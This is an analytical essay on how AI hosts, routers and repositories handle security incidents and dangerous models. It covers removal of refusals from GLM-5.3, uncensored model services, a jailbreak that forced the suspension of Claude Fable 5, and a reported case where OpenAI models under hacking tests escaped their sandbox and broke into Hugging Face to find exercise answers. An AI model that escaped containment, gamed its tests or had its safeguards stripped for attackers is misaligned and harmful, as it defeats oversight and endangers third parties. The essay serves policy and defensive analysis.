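Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Three days later, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers based on its own investigations and notified all potentially affected customers. OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for Zero Data Retention. Some belonged to providers Dragos had flagged, and the company removed others as a precaution.

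OpenRouter's post does not name the three providers it removed, and Network Security Magazine notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, as does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which relays an article by BleepingComputer. OpenRouter's post does link to security notices from those three companies, but in a list of announcements it has received from providers, and it adds that not all affected providers have posted publicly. The press may have read this list as a list of removals, so it is safer to treat the three as unnamed.

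The notices are useful in any case, because they describe three different ways of losing control of prompts. ENTER.CO summarises them as follows:

| Company | What happened, by its own account | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled DeepSeek requests from OpenRouter | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
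| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

Together AI could have limited the damage by not storing the samples. Phala's breach could have exposed prompts even if the company stored nothing, since an attacker on the server can read requests as they arrive. Novita's error lasted 167 days, probably because customers kept getting normal answers. Planted links could have revealed the error if the company that received them had opened them.

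OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network paths for signs that providers forward requests to others, and it requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before it relists an endpoint. The tests matter more than the assurances, because a provider that doesn't know about a breach can give a false assurance in good faith. OpenRouter should also vary how its tokens look, since thieves will learn to avoid easily recognised ones.

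### Tampering on the way and protected machines

A router or reseller can also change an answer after the right model has written it. Coin Insider summarises a study of 428 routers, 28 of them paid services sold through online shops and the rest free ones collected from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted. Two used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could have missed them. Obscure free routers are a poor guide to large companies such as OpenRouter, but the researchers found that no service gave customers a cryptographic way to confirm that an answer arrived as the provider sent it. Providers could make this possible by signing each answer, because any later change would invalidate the signature.

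Confidential computing uses special hardware designed to keep data in a sealed part of the machine that even its operator can't read. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded. If that statement covers the model's weights, a customer can check which model is running without statistical tests.

Hardware protection can keep the operator out, as intended, and still fail to stop an attacker who gets in through the software inside the protected area. This happened at NEAR AI, a company that sells this kind of protection. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a widely available program for running models, and gained control of a server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched the server process users' requests, including those in confidential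 mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users from a connected system.

NEAR AI has since patched the flaw. It publishes the code and settings of its confidential system so that anyone can verify what is running, including whether a server has the patched version. Before the patch, this check would not have helped customers avoid the attack unless they already knew about the flaw, because the vulnerable version of SGLang was the one that was supposed to be running.

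## Deciding whether to withdraw, restrict or keep a model

NEAR AI could patch the flaw in its server and keep offering the same models. A host can't fix a model this way when tests show that it builds working exploits and has weak safeguards, because the model's developer trained it to find and exploit flaws. The host has to decide whether to withdraw the model, restrict it or keep it as it is. If the law forbids the model, as with a tool for making child abuse images, the host has to withdraw it. The decision is harder for lawful models that both attackers and defenders want, such as GLM-5.3 and its abliterated copies.

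### The case for withdrawal

When a host carries models whose refusals have been removed, people can download one without knowing how abliteration works. A search for "uncensored" brings up thousands of them. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labelled with such tags, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. There were surely far fewer users than downloads, but the supply has grown very quickly. Hugging Face had only about 600 abliterated models in 2024, according to research relayed by Puresource News.

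Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He sees a difference between that and distributing such models to everyone without restriction, which he called "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so Kurtz has a reason to sound alarmed, but Woodward's point doesn't depend on how many attacks have already happened.

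Hosts also profit from the traffic, but in different ways. Hugging Face doesn't charge for ordinary downloads, so a popular uncensored model helps it only indirectly. An inference provider earns money on every answer, including the ones an attacker uses. It also supplies the hardware for models such as the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.3, which few people could run themselves.

Finally, hosts are among the few places where anyone can limit access to a model. For example, most of the models of real people that Civitai deleted do not seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face. Withdrawing a model can be worthwhile even if a determined criminal can still find it, because it stops people who would give up after a short search.

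### Copies elsewhere

The usual argument against withdrawal is that it is pointless because other copies survive. For abliterated models, the argument is even simpler, because anyone can make a new copy. With Heretic, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's program for removing refusals, this takes two lines of code and a few minutes, according to Puresource News. If a host removes the altered copy but keeps the original, a visitor with modest technical skill can soon recreate the altered version.

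Amateurs also seem to remove refusals about as well as professionals. The uploader whose GLM-5.3 copy Hugging Face removed in October claims that their other copy refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers reduced refusals in their own altered copy to 6%. The figures come from different tests, and the first is the uploader's own, but they give no reason to think that removing refusals takes rare expertise.

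The "few minutes" presumably refers to models of modest size. Altering GLM-5.3 requires a machine that can load hundreds of billions of parameters. Removing altered copies should therefore make more difference for very large models than for small ones, which is fortunate because large models are generally more dangerous.

### Defenders and researchers

In July 2026, Hugging Face urgently needed a capable model after AI models broke into its systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model on hacking exercises with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to look for them. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI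 agent behind internal breach* (2026), the intruders uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited the software that processes datasets, and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, but its security team also had to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 log entries. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an exploit from an attacker building one. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, later said the company had tried several models before it gave up on closed ones.

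The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work out the timeline of the attack and confirm which credentials the intruders had touched. No log had to leave the company's systems, which was important because the break-in involved stolen credentials.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no other company can filter or switch off, but much weaker evidence against withdrawing a particular model. GLM-5.2, which let Hugging Face continue its investigation, was considerably weaker at hacking than its successor, GLM-5.3, so a host could restrict GLM-5.3 and still keep GLM-5.2 for defenders.

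After the attack, Hugging Face recommended that defenders have a capable model ready in advance, according to The Stack. Anyone who has already stored a model's weights keeps them when a host withdraws it. Defenders can also register before an emergency for access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's hacking models, but they would then have to send their logs to an outside company.

Not everyone can do what Hugging Face did, however. GLM-5.2 has roughly 750 billion parameters, and a hospital under attack is unlikely to have a machine that can run it. The hospital would need a host to run the model, so the episode is at least as good a reason to keep such models in managed catalogues as to keep their files on repositories.

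On 27 July, the chipmaker Nvidia cited Hugging Face's experience of the attack when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models for cyber defence. Its members and others, including OpenAI, signed a letter that urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that his company had never advocated banning them. But he rejected the claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

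Amodei is right that the answer can differ from model to model. A model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them mostly helps the people who fix software, since they have the source code and can search it first. If a model can also build exploits, owners who are slow to install fixes are in more danger. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show which effect is larger, because the attacking models were OpenAI's and were running without safeguards. Wolf acknowledged that the features that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

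Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. They could hardly have discovered this through an endpoint that returns only text. Yet Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models. A university laboratory can fill in an access form and wait a few days, so restricting a model hinders researchers much less than withdrawing it.

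Weidmann's objection is broader, because he regards the removed safeguards as "censorship". Users may want direct answers to lawful questions that a model declines, but a small uncensored model can answer most of these, and the rule proposed earlier would allow such a model if it can't build exploits. Someone who wants the most capable hacking model without refusals needs a more specific reason than opposition to censorship.

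### Private companies as judges

A company that withdraws a lawful model decides for people who never agreed to rely on its judgment. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that openness ultimately makes technology safer. It also accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying against open competitors because those competitors have almost caught up. If that is true, a host could remove an open model because of safety arguments made by its developer's competitors.

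Still, a host that keeps the model also makes a choice for other people. The victims of an attack are often not the host's customers, so they can't protect themselves by switching to another host. Withdrawing a model also isn't a ban, as long as others remain free to offer it.

The objection is more serious for bigger hosts. When a small inference provider drops a model, customers have dozens of alternatives, but removing one from Hugging Face changes what most people can find. A large host should therefore publish its rule and its evidence, and let the uploader appeal. It could also rely on public findings where they exist. The US government had measured GLM-5.3's abilities but does not seem to have told hosts what to do about them, so each host had to decide for itself.

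### A decision rule

A host should withdraw a model if

*M* × *s* × *h* > *L* × *t* × *v*

On the left, *M* is the number of people who would misuse the model through this host, *s* is the share of them who would find no other copy, and *h* is the harm avoided for each person stopped. On the right, *L* is the number of legitimate users, *t* is the share of them who would lose access, and *v* is the value lost for each person who loses access. A nearly equivalent model counts as another copy for both groups.

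All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Input | Popular open-weight model | Closed endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People who would misuse it (*M*) | 500 | 500 |
| Share who find no other copy (*s*) | 2% | 80% |
| Harm avoided for each (*h*) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total harm avoided** | **$1 million** | **$40 million** |
| Legitimate users (*L*) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who lose access (*t*) | 10% | 80% |
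| Value lost for each (*v*) | $200 | $200 |
| **Total value lost** | **$4 million** | **$32 million** |
| Result | Keep | Withdraw |

The two models differ only in the shares of users who would lose access. In the first column, legitimate users are five times as likely as misusers to lose access, because many of them won't bother to look for another copy. If 10% of each group lost access instead, withdrawal would avoid $5 million of harm at a cost of $4 million, and the host should withdraw the open-weight model too. The existence of other copies is therefore a reason to keep a model only if misusers are more likely than legitimate users to switch to them.

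The harm per misuser most often decides the result because it is by far the least certain input. A host can count its users and ask them what they would do without the model, but it can't survey criminals, and its estimate of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large could reverse either result. The assumed harm is $100,000 per misuser, and the open-weight result reverses above $400,000 and the closed result below $80,000.

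A host can also estimate how much harm a withdrawal would have to prevent to outweigh the benefits lost. Withdrawing the open-weight model would stop ten people (2% of 500). If one of them would have carried out an attack that cost its victims $4 million, and the other nine would have achieved nothing, the harm prevented would equal the benefits lost. A security team can at least discuss whether that is plausible. For weapons that could kill many people, even a remote chance of an attack is enough to justify withdrawal. If each of the ten had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million, which is more than the $4 million needed.

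The host should make the same calculation for restrictions and choose the option with the largest net benefit. Suppose a customer check at the closed endpoint stopped 70% of misusers and drove away 5% of legitimate users. It would avoid $35 million of harm at a cost of $2 million, a net benefit of $33 million, compared with $8 million for withdrawal. A repository's access form that lets in anyone who ticks a box might stop 1% of misusers and drive away 2% of legitimate users. It would avoid $0.5 million of harm at a cost of $0.8 million, so having no form would be better.

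Hosts acting separately can also reach a worse result than hosts acting together. If all the large hosts withdrew the open-weight model at once, perhaps 40% of both groups would lose access. The joint withdrawal would avoid $20 million of harm at a cost of $16 million, even though each host acting alone is right to keep the model. An agreement among competitors to drop a product could raise questions under competition law, so a public standard that each host adopts separately would carry less legal risk.

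The rule treats a dollar of inconvenience to a user as equal to a dollar of damage to a victim. A host may reasonably think victims should count for more, because they gain nothing from the model and never accepted the risk. If the host counted victims' losses five times as much as users' losses, it would withdraw the open-weight model.

### Amazon's listing of GLM-5.3

Amazon Bedrock made GLM-5.3 available to eligible customers on 5 October 2026, 18 days after the US government's assessment and six days after Anthropic's report on the model's hacking ability. AWS does not seem to have published any special restriction that would explain the word "eligible". *Z.AI*, the AWS documentation page for the developer's models on Bedrock, lists GLM-5.3 beside three older models. It describes GLM-5.3 as suited to coding and long engineering tasks and sets no condition on who may use it.

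"Eligible" therefore probably means little more than having an AWS account in good standing and using a region where AWS offers the model. AWS also limited the earlier GLM 5 to selected regions (*Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). A security team that wants to rely on a stricter meaning should ask AWS to confirm it in writing.

AWS has restricted other models. According to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS limits that model to an initial list of approved organisations, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. IT Brief Australia reports that, for Claude Fable 5.1, Amazon may keep customers' requests and answers for up to 30 days and have its staff review them. By contrast, AWS gave every Bedrock user automatic access to two OpenAI models (*Amazon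 Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models*, 2025).

| Model and host | Condition of access |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview on Bedrock | The organisation is on an approved list |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock | Amazon may keep and review requests and answers |
| GLM-5.3 on Bedrock | "Eligible" customers; no special check published |
| OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock | None beyond a Bedrock account |
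| GLM-5.3 without refusals at Abliteration.ai | Payment, as far as its advertised features show |

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 build exploits about equally often in Anthropic's tests, but AWS treats them very differently. This is probably because Anthropic controls who gets Mythos Preview, while anyone can download GLM-5.3. If AWS limited GLM-5.3 on Bedrock to approved customers, some attackers would just use another host. Vercel, which runs a router, already offered the model. Cloudflare offers the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash to anyone with a paid plan or prepaid credits, according to its *Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash now available on Workers AI*.

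AWS also knows who holds each Bedrock account, bills for each use and runs automated abuse detection, so a careful attacker would probably go elsewhere. An attacker with a stolen account has less to fear, because the bill and the suspicion go to its owner, and easy model activation makes the account more useful. In the Dragos study, some of those who took planted AWS keys tried to activate models on Bedrock.

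On balance, AWS had a reasonable case for listing GLM-5.3, but not for listing it like any other coding model. It could have required a short application from customers doing security work and applied stricter filters to everyone else. Most customers would lose nothing, since they want the model for ordinary programming. If AWS did something like this privately, it should publish what it did, because customers and other hosts can't otherwise learn from its decision.

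### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai made the opposite choice and sells access to models because they don't refuse requests. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says customers can use an altered GLM-5.3 through a web browser or from their own programs. The company presents the service as a tool for offensive security and for testing AI agents. Its co-founder, Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. Critics, including Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI, worry about misuse.

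A company testing its network's defenses against an AI attacker needs a model that will attack the network, and GLM-5.2's log analysis would not help with that. But the buyer for this purpose is usually a business with a contract specifying which systems it may attack, and a host can ask to see the contract.

The company's sales page doesn't advertise any such check. *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, which dates from before the company added the altered GLM-5.3, offers models "without content restrictions", pay-per-use billing with no monthly subscription, and a promise not to keep requests or answers. An honest customer may want any of these features, for instance to avoid having a stranger store details of its weak points. Together, though, they make it hard for the host to notice an attack or help investigate one afterwards.

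Abliteration.ai also spares its customers the cost of renting suitable machines and the work of setting up the model. The decision rule depends partly on how many misusers would fail to find an equally easy substitute after a withdrawal. More would fail here than at a repository, where users already have to run the file themselves. Checking customers and their targets would preserve most of the model's value for defenders. If the company is unwilling to check, it should withdraw the altered GLM-5.3, because the harm prevented would probably outweigh the convenience lost.

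### How responsibility grows with control

A router should bear more responsibility for a particular misuse than a repository, and a host that runs the model should bear the most, because each knows more about the misuse than the one before and can do more to prevent it. The host can even stop running the model for an attacker in the middle of an attack.

Routers make choices that matter, even though they sometimes present themselves as neutral. According to Vercel's *GLM 5.3*, its gateway switches providers after a failure, as OpenRouter does, unless the customer has limited requests to named providers. If one provider withdraws GLM-5.3 because of attacks, this default could send the attacker's requests to another provider within moments. A router that keeps this default should at least find out why a provider has dropped a model and decide whether the reason applies to the other providers.

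When Vercel listed GLM 5.3, it knew about the ability that worries the model's critics. Its announcement, *GLM 5.3 now available on AI Gateway*, mentions Z.ai's claim that the model is better at discovering vulnerabilities, including by reasoning across the stages of an attack. This ability appeals to the developers who read such announcements.

Some services fall between a repository and a host that runs the model. SageMaker JumpStart, for example, lets AWS customers set up and manage a model themselves on AWS's machines. AWS added GLM-5.1, an older model in the same family, to that service (*Two new models for agentic coding and efficient AI are now available*, 2026). A company with several such products has to decide what to do with a model on all of them, because otherwise a customer can move to one that still offers it.

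A repository has the least control over each use, but its decision to release a model is the hardest to reverse. If an inference provider lists a model on Monday and finds on Friday that criminals are using it, the provider can cut off their access to its service by closing the endpoint. A repository that makes the same mistake will have spent four days giving out copies it can't take back. So although a repository bears less responsibility for any one attack, it has more reason to test a very capable model before publishing the files. An inference provider can rely more on what it learns from actual use, because it can monitor that use, filter it and stop it.

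### Conflicts of interest

Hosts often have a financial stake in their own estimates of a model's harm and value. *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (每经网, 2026) reports that AWS shares revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai based on how much customers use the model, so AWS earns more as use grows.

AWS and Z.ai don't seem to have published how they divide the revenue from GLM-5.3, but the terms for Anthropic's models give an idea. According to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3在亞馬遜上架 開啟海外收入分成合作模式*, about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or $2.16 billion, came through Amazon's and Google's clouds. The two clouds kept about $351 million (16%) of that. Z.ai's entire revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, roughly $135 million. If AWS sold that much GLM-5.3 and kept 16%, it would earn about $22 million, a trivial sum for a business with more than $100 billion in annual revenue.

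The fee alone is therefore unlikely to distort AWS's judgment. AWS probably worries more about losing customers to a rival cloud if Bedrock lacks a popular model. The financial pressure is far greater on a small company such as Abliteration.ai, whose whole business depends on the kind of model in dispute.

Amazon also has a financial reason to drop Z.ai's models, since it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Dropping GLM-5.3 after Anthropic's report would have looked like a favour to Anthropic even if the evidence justified it. AWS listed the model anyway, so the investment evidently didn't determine that decision, but it could still influence how strictly Amazon judges Anthropic's own models. HKU SPACE's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, which appears to reproduce an AWS statement, says that Amazon's testers worked with Anthropic to improve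 the protections of Fable 5. That involvement makes Amazon a poor choice as the only independent reviewer of those protections.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face creates a different conflict, because Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run the open models they download. It therefore has a reason to keep as many capable models available as possible. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was paying $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the site open. The price is nearly 130 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which The Stack puts at about $100 million, so Nvidia presumably values the site mainly for something other than its present income. Nvidia had launched its alliance for open models less than six weeks before the purchase became public.

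There is no public evidence that Nvidia has influenced a decision about a particular model. Hugging Face removed the advertised GLM-5.3 copy in October, after the purchase became public, so the purchase has not stopped all removals. But because Hugging Face didn't explain why it left similar models up, outsiders can't rule out a commercial reason.

Hosts can reduce these conflicts of interest without giving up their business. A host can disclose its fees from the developer and its investments in competitors whenever it publishes a decision. It can assign the decision to reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on sales. It can also hide the developer's name from them and show them only the test results, the safeguards and whether the weights are already public. If the reviewers would restrict one model and keep another with the same results, the host should have to explain the difference without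 mentioning the developers.

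## Carrying out a withdrawal

A host that withdraws a model has to preserve the evidence, avoid breaking its customers' software and explain its reason. The best-documented example is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, which a government forced. Because both models were closed, Anthropic could end all access within hours. A repository can't end access to files people have already downloaded, but it faces most of the same practical problems.

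### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Customers had lost access to both models by Friday night.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. In a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), one source said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among those who raised concerns. Amazon,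 an investor in Anthropic, would not confirm the calls, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers.

The claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act is less certain. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Fortune (2026) reports the same figure from "a source familiar with Anthropic", who may be the same person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention the call. It says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the reported deadline. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

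The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the legal basis was an export rule about use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic would have needed a licence before giving any foreign national access.

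### Preserving the evidence and hearing the developer

A host should first save all the evidence it used for its decision: the complaint, the model's page, a checksum of the exact version, the prompts and answers from its tests, and a record of which safeguards were on. It should then block access to the files and, where the law allows, keep a private copy for any appeal.

Anthropic writes that the government at first gave it only verbal evidence of what amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company then found a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and used it to repeat the work on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much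 weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had the most to lose, so someone else should repeat these tests, which are easy to rerun. A host that receives such a report could run the same prompts on a few older models before deciding what to do. The result wouldn't settle the whole dispute. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, so the government may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else might get past the safeguards. Testing for that would require trying the same technique on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos.

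The two sides also disagree about whether the developer had a fair hearing. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. Both accounts could be true, since a company will probably dispute a finding it thinks is trivial, and an official who thinks the finding is grave will take that as a refusal.

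A host can reduce this risk by writing to the developer with the evidence, the change it wants and a deadline. The deadline should depend on the harm. If a file installs a password stealer, the host should block it first and hear from the uploader afterwards. If a model has been public for months, another week adds little risk. In cases between these extremes, the host can restrict the disputed use while the developer replies. Anthropic eventually fixed Fable 5 with a filter for the behaviour in Amazon's report, and a rough version of that filter could have served as a temporary measure.

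### Choosing the scope

A host can withdraw a single version of a model, or withdraw the model from one product, region or group of customers. The narrowest scope that removes the harm is usually best, but the host has to be able to enforce it. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 also covered foreigners in the United States, so blocking other countries would not have been enough. Anthropic later confirmed that it had shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reports that AWS revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

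Access to Mythos 5 was easier to divide between customers because only a few vetted customers had it, and a set of US organisations got it back first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Checking every user's passport in case of a rare order seems excessive for an ordinary model. It is more reasonable for a host selling a model with unusual hacking abilities to know each account's organisation and country.

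Google made a much narrower withdrawal of Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had answered a question about her with an invented accusation of rape. At the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through the programming interface. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions.

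That scope was consistent with Google's explanation, because a member of the public using a chat window is more likely than a developer to take an answer as fact. It did less to address Blackburn's complaint, because the same weights could still generate the same false accusation in any product built on them, and many people had already downloaded them.

Runway went to the other extreme in August 2024, when it deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Many programs load a model by the name of its repository, so scripts and tutorials that named Runway's stopped working for anyone without a saved copy. Volunteers uploaded copies under other accounts, and once developers had found the problem, they could usually fix a program by changing one line.

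The deletion therefore interrupted a lot of legitimate work while the model stayed easy to get. Developers also had to decide whether to trust a stranger's copy, which someone could use to spread malware. Runway does not seem to have explained its reasons publicly. A notice on the page would have been enough if it only wanted to stop maintaining the model. To stop abuse, Hugging Face would have had to remove the copies too.

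### Telling customers and offering a replacement

Customers normally get weeks or months of notice before a model is retired. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, and named at least one alternative for each. It also let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six. The terms for Fable 5 on Bedrock were more generous. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives an end-of-life date no earlier than June 2027, after a legacy period of at least six months. But customers had the model for only three days and lost it the same evening the order arrived.

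IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice AWS posted on its status page. GitHub (2026) put its Copilot notice at the top of the post that had announced Fable 5 three days earlier, where anyone looking up the model would see it. Vercel's notice for its router, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, was the shortest. It was also the most useful in one respect, because Vercel said it did not know "if or when" access would return, so customers could plan for a long absence.

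| Notice | Warning | Alternatives | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, six retired models | 32 days | Named for each model | None planned |
| AWS, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | All other models, with Opus 4.8 named | No date |
| GitHub, Fable 5 | None | Other Claude models, with three named | No date |
| Vercel, Fable 5 | None | "Other Anthropic models" | Openly unknown |

Customers also need to know what their software will do. In a message to developers reproduced in am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, Anthropic announced that new sessions in its own products would start on the user's default model or Opus 4.8. Running sessions with Fable 5, and requests for it from customers' programs, would end with an error. This division was sensible because a person can see that a chat has switched to Opus 4.8, but a program that asked for Fable 5 might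 record another model's answer as Fable's.

The error code a host returns also matters. LLM Gateway, a smaller router, separately suspended Fable 5 over a usage policy dispute. According to its *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, requests now return a clear error and automatic routing skips the model. The company called the suspension temporary, but the error carries the code 410, which by web convention means that a resource is gone, probably permanently. A customer's program that follows the convention could drop Fable 5 from its list and never check whether it had come back.

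Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told the magazine that almost nobody had taken seriously the idea that the US could cut off access, and that no alternative was ready. The immediate damage was probably modest, because few companies could have rebuilt their work around a model in three days, and the models they had used the week before still worked. The same order would have been far more disruptive a year later.

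Some customers looked for other models. By 3 July, the open-weight GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, and Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts partly attributed this to the US curbs. But GLM-5.2 had only come out in June and cost about a sixth as much as the leading closed American models, so it would have gained users anyway. A host should still consider where its customers will go, because anyone who moved from Fable 5 to downloaded weights was no longer covered by Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

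A replacement should not have the fault that led to the withdrawal. Anthropic steered customers to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's own tests showed could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. If the danger was that a model could find those vulnerabilities, the suspension did very little to reduce it.

### Publishing reasons and allowing an appeal

According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. In an account published the same evening, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

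AWS and GitHub referred customers to that statement. Customers learned the reason for the withdrawal mainly from the company that objected to it, while the officials' account came from Sacks and unnamed sources. A host should publish its own short explanation of the rule or order it acted on, the kind of evidence and the scope of the withdrawal. In the EU, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons in any case.

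AWS's notice also left out Amazon's part in the events. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, but it could have disclosed that its own researchers found the problem. That would have helped customers judge the decision, and it might have reflected well on Amazon because it had reported a company it partly owns.

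Anthropic's appeal was informal. Fortune (2026) reports that about 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on the Monday after the shutdown, according to 赵.

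An individual whose model is removed from a repository can't arrange a meeting with the commerce secretary's staff, so the host should provide the test results, a reviewer who took no part in the first decision, and an answer within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days. The model can stay blocked during the review if its release would be hard to reverse.

### Setting conditions for return

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Vercel restored it that day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock, with some changes to the regions.

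Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also admits that the classifier stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, but gives no figure. If the classifier wrongly stopped even one request in 200, a coding agent that made 100 independent requests would have about a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised Vercel's customers to name other models to take over when the classifier stopped a request. She described Fable 5 as the same model with updated classifiers, but customers whose software depended on it still had good reason to repeat their tests.

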